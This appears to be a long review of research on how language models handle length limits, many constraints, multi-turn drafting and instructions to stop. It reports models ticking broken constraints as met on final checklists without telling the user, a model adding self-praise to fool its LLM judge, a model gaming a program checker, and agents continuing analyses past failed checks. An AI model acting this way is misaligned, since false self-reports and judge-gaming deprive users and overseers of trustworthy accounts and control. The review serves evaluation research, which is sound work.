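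The models failed partly because they couldn't keep track of how much they had written. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to add a word count at the end, models tended to exceed short limits and understate their word count, and to fall short of long limits and overstate it. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the number in the request, whatever the actual length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could draft a reply and count its words in its reasoning step, but this helped only with short texts. Of the 26 models, 21 did worse when the source material was long. When asked for 8,192 words, the models ended early or refused the task in more than a tenth of replies, on average.

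Length also varies between attempts at the same request, which a single reply can't show. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) sent each request five times. One test asked for a text in 100 sections, totalling 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 959 words in seven sections, with a standard deviation of 326 words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more consistent, with a standard deviation of about three words, but it stopped after roughly 176 words every time.

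The failures followed two main patterns. A model might stop after 10 of 40 sections, sometimes with a line expressing hope that the sections were helpful, or it might write the first few sections and then skip to the last. The second pattern is a bigger problem in a document, because a text with an introduction and a conclusion looks finished even without its middle sections.

He and colleagues then changed how the software picked tokens for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that had averaged 445 words. They blocked the end-of-turn token until the last section and made the next heading much more likely once a section was long enough. The average rose to 15,651 words, and an LLM judge's content score didn't fall. So the model could write far more than it usually did, and its outputs had been short largely because it ended them early.

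Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the best current models no longer have such low ceilings. The shortest brief that GPT-6 Astra wrote without a limit in MA-Bench had 5,794 words. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues didn't set a minimum or an exact length, so their results don't show whether newer models can hit a target of 20,000 words. The length of some newer models' output also still varies widely. With the same 3,000-word limit, Mistral Medium 3.5's briefs ranged from 1,716 to 6,995 words and GPT-6 Astra's from 2,146 to 2,504, although differences between the ten crises may explain some of that spread. A model asked for an 1,800-word handbook now seems more likely to write too much than too little.

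### What counts as excess

The benchmarks also differ in which words they count as surplus. YapBench counts everything beyond the minimal answer, while MA-Bench rewards each required point and ignores length. A third standard appears in a transcript published with *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026), a study of how well models predict and explain their own behaviour. In the transcript, a judge model rates how wordy replies are from 0 to 4. After each round, a second model looks at the judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's instructions.

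One reply gave a chemical symbol and added some facts about silicon. The judge treated those facts as unnecessary and gave the reply a 3, but the reference score was 2. The judge also gave a 4 to several long lists and explanations with a reference score of 2. Once the instructions reserved 3 and 4 for replies that repeated themselves, the judge gave the silicon reply a 2.

Under the reference scores, extra facts thus appear acceptable if they are relevant, whereas YapBench would count everything after "Si" as excess. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from a handful of replies. The second model also wrote the description of each score during the exercise, so a 2 doesn't necessarily mean that people found the length acceptable.

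The two standards would still lead to different judgments of the handbook. If the part on leave explains the booking procedure twice, the repetition is surplus under both. If it also includes an unrequested paragraph on carrying unused days into the next year, that paragraph is surplus only under the stricter standard, and the owner might be glad to have it.

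## Tests of constraints in documents with several sections

A long document usually has other constraints besides a word limit. Suppose the handbook owner sets a word limit and two required topics for each of the six parts, and wants a friendly tone and plain language throughout. That makes 20 constraints, and a finished handbook can miss one without looking wrong. Several benchmarks measure how many such constraints models meet, though most use texts shorter than a handbook.

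### Programs and judges

A program can check some constraints, such as a minimum word count or a required keyword. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 25 kinds of constraint like this, and the newer IFBench has 58 others, by the count in *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025). *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced IFBench, showed that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints and had trouble with unfamiliar ones. By the paper's own account, its constraints can seem contrived because it includes only those a program can check.

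A program that checks constraints gives the same verdict every time, but it can't detect whether a reply does what the user wanted. Goldstein and colleagues published an example from their training run on IFTrain. The model had to say how many solutions an equation has and use quotation marks nested three deep. It wrote a string of quoted numbers that ran up to 427 and received full marks, though it hadn't answered the question.

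Checklists scored by an LLM judge cover more. An expert breaks each request into yes-or-no criteria, and the judge checks the reply against each one. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such checklists for 1,645 conversations. A similar checklist, which the researchers used to train their own judge, requires a guide to hiking in the Ozarks to have five to eight hikes in order of duration, bold trail names, italic and underlined headings, and replacements for two trails from the previous turn.

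In the benchmark, a reply passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 passed 86.9% of complex single requests and 73.9% of requests that depended on earlier turns. The researchers kept only prompts on which a model had already failed, so models probably fail ordinary requests less often.

The ComplexConstraints benchmark has longer checklists and is closer to professional drafting. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,559 criteria for 75 prompts, with 10 to 40 per prompt. Some criteria cover things the user didn't state but clearly needs. For example, someone who summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with the language doesn't want a beginner's vocabulary list. In June 2026, the best of 18 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the criteria on 40.4% of the tasks.

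Judges make mistakes that programs don't. When one criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, the judge marked "his heart" as a violation, so Mehta and colleagues had to define alliteration more precisely. They tested each criterion by editing a reply so that the correct verdict changed, then checking that the judge's verdict changed too. In early training runs by He and colleagues, a model learned to add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge.

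Judge models can also be far too lenient. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review and experiment on how models handle many instructions, describes a test with ten constraints per prompt. A judge model put the success rate at 65.7%, while a program put it at 21.3%. The review also covers older benchmarks, including FollowBench, which added up to five constraints one at a time, and LongGenBench, which set requirements for particular places in a very long text. Qwen2-72B met only 24% of LongGenBench's requirements at 16,000 tokens.

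### How small failure rates compound

If a model meets each of 20 independent constraints 95% of the time, it meets all 20 in 0.95^20, or about 36%, of its replies. To meet all 20 in 90% of its replies, it would have to meet each constraint about 99.5% of the time. A typical ComplexConstraints prompt has 19 criteria, so by the same arithmetic, passing 40.4% of tasks corresponds to meeting roughly 95% of the criteria.

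*SWE-IF* (2025) found a similar decline in coding tasks, where most advanced models met every constraint less than half the time when there were three or more. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that programs kept passing their functional tests as the number of instructions grew, but fewer also followed every instruction. A handbook could likewise include every part the owner asked for but fail to meet a few of the owner's conditions.

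The 36% figure depends on the constraints being independent, meaning that missing one makes missing another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the chance of meeting all 20 could be anywhere from 0%, if every reply missed exactly one constraint, to 95%, if the same 5% of replies missed every constraint.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested whether failures on different constraints are related. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve program-checked constraints, and the failures were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.067. The main exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a model that writes one sentence too few can fail both an acrostic and a required number of sentences.

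However, each constraint became harder to meet as the number grew. The average pass rate with k constraints was about

72% × 0.922^(k − 1)

which falls from 72% for a single constraint to 41% for eight. A model that meets a constraint 95% of the time on its own will therefore probably meet it less often among 20, in which case 36% is too optimistic.

Multiplying averages can also underestimate how often models succeed completely. Raising 41% to the eighth power predicts complete success in fewer than one reply in a thousand, but the models achieved it in 5.7% of replies. The average combines strong and weak models, and the strong ones probably account for most of the complete successes. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen models, met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven constraints. Asking models to plan before writing didn't help. Letting them revise their text,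 or giving them five attempts, raised the number of constraints they could handle by only one or two.

These results don't transfer directly to a handbook, because many of the constraints were puzzles, such as writing an essay without the letter "e". Vasileva also removed combinations that no text could satisfy, whereas real requests sometimes contain conflicts. Anand and Chattaraj kept such combinations in *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026). In one of their tests, GPT-5-mini received eight instructions and obeyed the one to reply in JSON, a data format that has no headings. This broke four others, including the instructions to include a heading called "Assumptions" and to write entirely in lower case.

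In the benchmark from *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), 15 of the 231 pairs of instructions were logically impossible to satisfy together. In about 12% of the remaining pairs, models met both instructions less often than the success rates for the individual instructions predicted. The confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%, so the true share may be lower. The paper also attributes part of the decline in performance under many instructions to milder conflicts, where meeting both instructions is possible but difficult. A 300-word limit on a part that has to cover ten topics would be one example.

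### Documents written to an outline

LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein and colleagues released with LIFT-Train in October 2026, comes closest to the handbook. It asks for a document with a given outline and ties each constraint to a section. For comparison, some of its 784 tasks have no outline. The researchers had 17 models attempt every task eight times.

One task is to write a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, with a title and three sections. The history section must discuss the championships' significance, explain their origins, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. The other two sections have their own constraints. A program checks the language and counts the word, and an LLM judge decides whether the section covers its topics. Both checks apply only to that section, so German text elsewhere doesn't count.

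LIFT-Bench scores a document with the same formula that sets the reward in LIFT-Train:

0.1 × share of structure checks passed + 0.9 × share of other constraints met

The structure checks require the exact title and at least one paragraph in every section, which makes four checks for this task. Suppose each section has four other constraints. If the model follows the outline but writes the history section in English, the document scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 11/12, or 0.925. If it leaves out the last section, it passes three of the four structure checks and can meet at most eight of the twelve constraints, for a score of at most 0.675.

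A document with all three sections plus an unrequested glossary and FAQ can score 1.0. The prompt requires the model to match the outline's headings exactly, but the detailed scoring rules in the paper's appendices don't deduct points for extra sections. None of the constraint types limits length, so padding doesn't lower the score unless it breaks another constraint, such as a maximum number of uses of a word.

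The table gives scores for eight of the models. The first two columns are for short documents.

| Model | Outline, fewest constraints | Outline, most constraints | Average with outline | Average without outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.66 |
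| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

With an average of 0.96, fewer than half of the documents may be entirely correct. A model that met each of 20 independent constraints 96% of the time would meet all of them in only about 44% of documents. Still, the strongest models did what most of the sections required, which is far better than the older models that skipped whole sections of long texts.

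The tasks in the first two columns share topics and outlines, so the effect of density, the number of constraints per section, is fairly clear. A constrained section has up to two program-checked and two judged constraints in the lightest version, and up to four of each in the heaviest. From the lightest to the heaviest, GPT-5.5's score fell by four points, while GPT-5 nano's fell by a third. Judged constraints, most of which concern content, lowered GPT-5 nano's score more than program-checked ones did.

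Goldstein and colleagues also tested whether constraints in one section affect the others. They compared sections with the same number of constraints in documents that had more or fewer constraints elsewhere. The benchmark has four levels of density, and each step up lowered a section's score by an average of 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8. With a leading model, the handbook owner could therefore add detailed requirements to the part on pay with little effect on the part on leave, but with a small, cheap model the part on leave may get noticeably worse.

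### Why outlined and flat tasks aren't a fair comparison

GPT-5.5 scored 25 points lower on flat tasks, which have no outline, than on tasks with one. The two kinds of task also differ in several other ways, so this gap is not enough to conclude that an outline makes models follow instructions better.

The researchers generated the flat tasks in a separate run, so the constraints differ. A constraint in a flat task also applies to the whole document, which can make it harder to meet. An instruction to write in German, for example, covers every paragraph. Flat prompts put the constraints in running prose, while outlined prompts list them under each heading. Structure checks also make up a tenth of the score for an outlined task, and leading models nearly always pass them, but this could explain only about three of the 25 points.

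Flat tasks, which have no outline, have at most ten constraints, while outlined tasks have as many as 80. GPT-5 nano does poorly with large numbers of constraints, which probably explains why it scored higher without an outline (0.71) than with one (0.59). When the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models scored significantly lower on the flat ones. The number of constraints therefore can't explain the drop, but differences in wording, scope and content still could. A fair test would give models the same constraints with and without an outline.

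The judge adds more uncertainty. Its F1 score against human labels was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That score averages its performance on passes and failures, which differed widely. The judge accepted 221 of the 227 cases that people had accepted, but it also accepted 45 of the 78 that people had rejected.

If those error rates held across the benchmark, a model that met 90% of the judged constraints would get credit for about 93%, and one that met 70% would get credit for about 85%. The 20-point gap between them would shrink to eight points. The researchers chose cases with a mix of verdicts, so the true error rates may differ, but the judge probably makes weaker models look better than they are. In a handbook, for example, a missed failure could be a section on dismissal that never gives the notice period.

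The judge was even more lenient when given the full request and the whole document instead of the relevant section, accepting 292 of the 305 cases. It may therefore be more lenient on flat tasks, where it has to read the entire document. If so, the real gap between outlined and flat tasks is larger than the measured gap. Other benchmarks whose judges read complete replies could have the same problem.

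### Which constraints models miss

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, looked more closely at individual constraints. Their benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 requests for short business texts, such as marketing emails and internal memos. Each request includes between one and 20 constraints from a list of 21. Programs checked the format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini judged matters such as tone. The results for three of the seven models show how uneven compliance was:

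| Constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the body in lists with dashes | 66% | 42% | 99% |
| Reach a set score for reading ease | 60% | 54% | 81% |
| Avoid unsupported superlatives | 75% | 71% | 69% |
| Keep paragraphs to two to four sentences | 82% | 64% | 88% |
| Write two or three paragraphs | 85% | 99% | 81% |
| Keep sentences to 25 words or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
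| Use the requested tone | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date. The tests behind the perfect scores were also too lenient. A reply passed the test for short sentences if at least half were short enough, and it passed for tone if the judge gave it five out of ten, a score the instructions defined as neutral. Tone might look harder under a stricter standard.

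Some of the low scores may come from conflicts between constraints. For nearly all the models, using the required keywords was negatively correlated with meeting the target for reading ease, at around −0.3. A likely reason is that long or technical keywords make a text harder to read. The handbook's part on pay would have the same conflict if it had to use the official names of tax forms and also be easy to read.

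Other constraints tended to succeed or fail together. In Qwen3 8B's replies, short paragraphs and a low paragraph count had a correlation of 0.78, possibly because both depend on where the model puts line breaks. Correlations this strong are another reason to treat the compounding calculation as a rough guide.

Vasileva found that models have particular trouble with constraints they must keep track of throughout a reply. As the number of constraints grew, performance on structural ones, such as the number of sentences, fell about twice as fast as performance on word choice. Models often narrowly missed a target, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50. Including one required word was much easier. A long list of demands therefore seems more likely to make a model break a limit of 300 words per part than ignore an instruction to mention the booking system.

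Reordering the constraints doesn't seem to be a simple remedy. In MOSAIC, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed earlier constraints more reliably, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral did better on later ones. Vasileva randomized the order and found almost no effect. Moving the word limit to the top of the request might help one model and hinder another.

### Extra sections and early delivery

These benchmarks mostly reward content that the user asked for, though some constraints restrict what a model can add. AdvancedIF includes instructions about length and things to avoid, and MOSAIC sometimes limits the number of paragraphs. He and colleagues also added a training criterion against verbose self-evaluation after their model began praising its own replies. But extra text usually doesn't lower a score unless a constraint rules it out. The same is true of LIFT-Train, so training on it wouldn't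 discourage a model from adding a glossary.

Waiting for approval gets even less attention. LIFT-Bench and ComplexConstraints consist of single requests for finished work, so the model never has to stop and wait. AdvancedIF includes longer conversations, but its checklists apply only to the final reply, and stopping for approval isn't among its target skills.

Such scores could be misleading for the staged handbook. Under LIFT-Bench's scoring rules, the 4,000-word handbook that arrived too early could score 1.0, even with its glossary and FAQ, as long as the six parts covered their topics. The outline alone, which was all the owner had asked for at that point, would score close to zero.

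## Simulated conversations: how drafts grow over several turns

Researchers simulate conversations to study how a model revises a draft after the user responds, which scoring a single reply can't show. They keep the task fixed and change only how it reaches the model, using either a fixed script of user messages or a second language model that plays the user. The task can arrive in one message or in six, and later messages can ask for changes or just tell the model to continue. These experiments show how models respond to particular messages, but not how often those responses occur in ordinary use, where users change their minds and lose patience.

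### One request split into pieces

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's accompanying code page, *Lost in Conversation*. The researchers split 600 complete instructions into pieces that together carry the same information. In one arithmetic problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when there will be 60. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

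GPT-4o mini usually played the user. It could see all the pieces, and at each turn it chose the one that best fitted the conversation, rephrased it and sent it. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. This gave the tested models an advantage over the single-message version, because they could attempt each task several times instead of once.

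The six tasks were writing Python functions, database queries, commands for software tools, solutions to word problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and setting with 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the original score, so the rewording involved in splitting the instruction explains little of the loss.

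Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's better runs on an instruction scored only 16% lower than before, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause the problem.

### Early answers and what they leave behind

Models often gave a full answer before they had the information for it. With database queries and tool commands, they usually did so at the first message. The timing varied more for programs and word problems, where conversations averaged 30.9 points if the first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 if it came in the last fifth. This correlation doesn't prove that answering early lowered the scores, because models may have waited mainly on problems where the missing information was obvious.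 But it fits the researchers' explanation that a premature answer contains guesses that later conflict with what the user says.

These models broke no instruction, because nobody had told them that more information was coming or asked them to wait. The handbook's owner, however, did both by asking for the outline first.

In programming, database and summary tasks, answers also grew longer with successive attempts, starting at about the length of an answer to the complete instruction. Across these tasks and the table captions, final attempts tended to be 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Laban and colleagues call this *answer bloat*. They measured only the program, query or text, so added explanation can't account for the growth. They attribute it to models failing to withdraw their early assumptions. For instance, a model might draft the handbook's part on hours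 for a day shift and, when told that half the firm works nights, add a section on nights without revising the rules that no longer apply to everyone.

Some of the growth may come from the mix of conversations, since instructions with more pieces allow more attempts and may need longer answers. But even correct programs averaged 850 characters in the split conversations, 27% more than the 668 in the single-message version. Correct database queries were 14% longer. The shorter programs passed the same kind of tests, so much of the extra code was probably unnecessary.

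Longer replies were also associated with worse results. For each model and instruction, the researchers sorted the ten conversations by average reply length. Programs scored 55.3 in the shortest fifth and 42.5 in the longest. Five of the six tasks showed this pattern, all except tool commands.

All six tasks are analytical, so the results don't directly cover open-ended writing. A seventh task, translation, suggests that some documents may be largely unaffected. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received ten-sentence German documents two sentences at a time and translated everything they had received so far. Their scores didn't fall, probably because each message added text without changing what came before. A handbook resembles this task if its parts stand alone, but it is more like the programming task if a late fact changes several of them.

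### Results with newer models

Newer models lose slightly less accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran the experiment on these models, the drop was 33% instead of 39%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss ranged from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, a small open model, with Grok 4.5 at 0.164. To test whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss, they replayed each split conversation with the same user messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last answer again.

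Blanking the history raised the average score from 0.550 to 0.577, only about a seventh of the average loss from splitting. Scores for tool commands rose by 0.223, but those for programs fell by 0.133, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is useful to build on. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failed conversations now succeeded, while 195 of 1,329 successful ones now failed. Rerunning an answer can by itself change whether it succeeds, but on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, blanking the history raised scores by 0.358 more than rerunning did. Early guesses can therefore lower scores when they stay in the conversation, but deleting every earlier reply would also remove useful work.

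Other follow-ups qualify the original result. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that Laban's team shuffled the pieces, so a message might modify something the user hadn't yet defined. The objection seems overstated, because the simulated user chose pieces to fit the conversation. The team had also discarded instructions if scores fell by more than a fifth when the pieces appeared in random order in one message.

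*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, although at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. In *ToolTurns* (2026), which tests agents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. The drop can't be attributed to the conversation alone, because the judge didn't have the evidence the agent had gathered with its tools for earlier requests.

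### DriftBench: revising a research proposal

DriftBench, from Kruthof's (2026) *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, is closer to document drafting. Seven models wrote research proposals from 38 briefs in 24 fields. Each brief contains a research question, five to eight hard constraints and three to five banned moves. In one brief, the study must test whether vaccine hesitancy in US counties predicts the peak of measles outbreaks. It must exclude counties with fewer than 10,000 residents and may not add a simulation of how the disease spreads.

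Standing instructions told every model to prefer the simplest sufficient design and to refuse any refinement that would break a hard constraint. Kruthof then compared four conditions:

- **Single reply:** The model writes the final proposal at once.
- **Neutral:** The user asks for an initial idea, says "Continue" four times, and then asks for the final proposal.
- **Pressure:** The four middle messages ask for more novelty, a clearer mechanism, one more component and a tighter causal story.
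- **Checkpointed:** The user sends the same pressure messages, but the model also has to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns.

Each model worked on each brief twice per condition, and 2,116 usable runs remained after a few failures. A language model counted the methodological elements in a large subset of the proposals. Proposals averaged 9.7 elements in single replies, 10.1 in neutral conversations, 14.6 in pressure conversations and 13.7 in checkpointed ones. All seven models produced more complex proposals under pressure than in a single reply. The proposals written under pressure were also more complex than single replies of the same length.

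### How much of the growth was requested

Not all of this growth is scope expansion, because the user asked for more. One pressure message begins "Add one more component", and it's hard to make a study more novel or its mechanism clearer without adding something. The four messages produced 4.9 more elements than a single reply, or about 1.2 per message, and a user who meant those requests might be happy with the result.

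But most of the growth came before the models were explicitly asked for a component. Kruthof had Claude Opus 4.6 rescore the output of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after each turn, on a scale from 0 (no unnecessary complexity) to 4. Under pressure, their average score rose by 1.13 after a request to make the idea more novel and publishable while keeping it feasible. It rose by another 0.51 over the next three turns, including the one that asked for a component. The models apparently responded to a request for improvement by adding things.

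In the neutral condition, which had the extra turns without those requests, telling the model to continue four times added only 0.4 elements, less than a tenth of the increase under pressure. The effect of turn count alone may be even smaller, because "continue" itself invites the model to elaborate.

Comparing how well the proposals kept to the constraints is harder because the judges differ. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored all the single replies and pressure runs. In the other two conditions, GPT-5.4 scored Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus scored the other six models. GPT-5.4 scores about half a point lower on a 0-to-4 scale, where 4 means the proposal fully respects every hard constraint. The published averages fall from 3.77 for single replies to 3.66 for neutral conversations, but only the second figure includes GPT-5.4's scores for Sonnet. Each row of the following table uses one judge.

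| Model | Judge | Single reply | "Continue" | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | 3.93 | 3.96 | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Opus 4.6 | 3.89 | 3.93 | 3.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.6 | 3.92 | 3.91 | 3.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | Opus 4.6 | 3.73 | 3.76 | 3.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Opus 4.6 | 3.61 | 3.71 | 3.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Opus 4.6 | 3.41 | 3.46 | 2.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | 3.05 | 2.86 | 2.42 |

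With the judges matched, the average score no longer falls between single replies (3.65) and neutral conversations (3.66), though it is lower under pressure (3.33). Sonnet 4.6 is the only model that did noticeably worse when told to continue, and its complexity score also rose, from 2.03 to 3.28. For the other models, what the messages said mattered far more than how many there were.

The objection is also weaker for constraints than for growth. A request for one more component doesn't cancel a limit on which counties to include, and the standing instructions covered exactly this conflict. A model could satisfy both, since GPT-5.4's proposals became more complex under pressure while its adherence to the constraints hardly changed.

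### Restating a constraint while breaking it

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof's software copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy only, to restate the research question, hard constraints and banned moves. A run counts as "knows but violates" if the last restatement was at least 80% accurate but the judge gave the final proposal less than 4 for adherence. Every pressure run met the accuracy threshold after Kruthof reran Gemini 3.1 Pro's restatements with a higher length cap.

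| Model | Pressure, Opus 4.6 judge | Pressure, GPT-5.4 judge | Checkpointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 86.8% (GPT-5.4 judge) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 92.1% |

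The two judges disagree so much because most proposals score either 3 or 4, and the cut-off lies between them. A score of 3 means the proposal stretches one constraint or handles it ambiguously. About 91% of the runs that Opus counted as "knows but violates" scored 3. The rates also include faults unrelated to pressure, since about a third of the single replies also scored below 4.

The measles brief shows both problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's first proposal, written before any pressure, set the minimum population at 1,000 instead of 10,000. The error stayed in every later proposal, and the model marked the constraint as met in its final checklist, even though its last restatement gave the correct figure. The holistic judge scored the final proposal 3, while a second judging method, which checked each constraint separately, marked the population constraint as violated.

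Four volunteers, including Kruthof, labelled 109 proposals without knowing the model or the condition, which provides a partial check on the judges. They found at least one outright violation in 7.7% of single replies (2 of 26), 21.4% of neutral runs (3 of 14) and 36.6% of pressure runs (15 of 41). The exact rates are uncertain because the groups are small and some raters were much stricter than others. Still, humans and the per-constraint judge both made 486 of the same constraint checks, and humans found 27 violations where the judge found none. The problem may therefore be worse than the judges' preference for the label "stretched" suggests.

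The models almost never reported departing from the brief. For five of the models, the judge found 282 departures in the pressure and checkpointed runs. The final checklists covered the broken constraint in 229 of these cases and marked it as met in 223, sometimes with a hedge, but never marked it as broken. A model openly disclosed the departure to the user in its final message in only two cases. The owner of a handbook could likewise receive a 400-word part with "under 300 words" ticked on its checklist.

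### What checkpoints changed

Making the models go back over the brief helped some of them. Qwen3-235B's "knows but violates" rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0%, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 98.7% to 86.8% under the same GPT-5.4 judge. An output cap had cut off many of Sonnet's proposals, but among the complete ones the rate fell from 100% (26 of 26) to 55% (11 of 20). The rates for Llama, Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little or not at all. Human raters found violations in 35.7% of the checkpointed runs they saw, almost the same as without checkpoints.

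Complexity still grew with checkpoints. Its average score was 1.64, compared with 1.83 without them and 0.35 for single replies scored by the same judges. This isn't very surprising, because the reminder was about the brief, but the next message again asked for a stronger study.

More specific warnings didn't reliably work either. In a test on four models, GPT-5.4-mini checked the constraints after each turn and warned the model when it found a clear violation. Flash-Lite's rate fell from 76.3% to 50.0%, but Sonnet, Llama and Qwen showed no detectable improvement. With only about 38 runs per model, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

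### Is forgetting to blame?

The DriftBench results don't fit the simplest version of the common assumption that models break early instructions because they forget them. The brief was still in the conversation, which never filled more than 6.3% of the text a model could take in, and the models could reproduce it on request. If forgetting were the cause, going back over the brief should have fixed the problem, but it did little for several models.

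The model may still give the brief too little weight while it writes, because a request for a stronger design doesn't direct it back to the brief as a request for the constraints does. Laban and colleagues found something similar in the summary task. After eight batches of documents, 20% of the models' citations were to the last batch, but only 8% each were to the second and third. Kruthof leaves open whether the models favour the latest message or are trying to make the proposal look impressive. Models responded very differently to the same messages, so neither habit is inevitable.

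Laban's team also tested reminders on four of their tasks. GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the pieces arrived one at a time, 65.3 when every message repeated the earlier pieces, and 76.6 when a last message listed them all. It scored 90.9 when given the same list in a fresh conversation. The model had all the information in both of the last two cases, so the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers, probably caused the 14-point difference.

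DriftBench's conversations have only six turns, and forgetting may matter more in much longer ones. The results may also not carry over to other kinds of work. In a pilot with ten coding briefs, Flash-Lite fell short of full adherence in 19 of 20 single replies, which left almost no room for pressure to make adherence worse. For proposals of this length, though, a correct answer to "what limits did I set?" is very weak evidence that the draft respects them.

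## Tests of whether models stop where they were told to

Most of the evidence on stopping comes from tests of agents doing coding, office or analysis work, because hardly anyone has tested a request like "write the outline, then wait". Depending on the test, the agent has to halt an analysis when a check fails, answer a question without changing anything, or leave alone anything the user didn't mention.

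The handbook owner's request is easier to follow than most of these. The owner says where to stop, and the model can tell when the outline is finished, whereas the agents usually had to work out for themselves that they had reached a limit. Stopping halfway is also unusual for agents. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agent systems typically ran a task from start to finish and left the user to inspect the final result. The failure rates in these tests therefore probably overstate how often a chat model ignores a plain instruction to wait.

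Developers have a strong reason to train agents not to go beyond their instructions, because an agent that does may delete someone's files. Writing six unapproved parts of a handbook looks harmless, so a model may have learned less restraint when drafting documents. Tests of agents are therefore better evidence about what makes a model more likely to stop than about how often it would stop while drafting.

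### Analyses that should halt when a check fails

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 tasks modelled on industrial quality-control projects. These projects go through several stages, and some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a factory's reject rate means little if its inspectors can't tell which items are faulty.

A fork is a point where the result of a check determines what the agent should do next. If the check succeeds, the agent should continue ("go"). If it fails, the agent should stop or take a different route ("no-go"). For 40 of these forks, the researchers generated one version of the data in which the check succeeds and another in which it fails, keeping the rest of the project the same. Without both versions, an agent could appear to follow the checks perfectly by stopping at every fork.

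In *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), a model repeatedly chooses between taking a reward and waiting, and the user's instruction always favours the option with the smaller reward. The user tells the model to wait in one conversation and to take the reward in the other, which separates obedience from a general preference for waiting. A test of whether models obey "write the outline, then wait" would need a similar design.

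At the paired decision points in DMAIC-Bench, the models averaged 92% when they should continue and 19% when they should stop. In one task, factory inspectors accept or reject circuit boards by eye, and a first study shows that their decisions often differ from an agreed answer key. The factory rewrites its criteria, but a second study shows that the decisions are still unreliable, so the agent should report this and stop. All 13 models calculated the second result correctly and then analysed the reject rate anyway. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the new criteria had not established a reliable measurement system, but still ran four analyses that depended on one.

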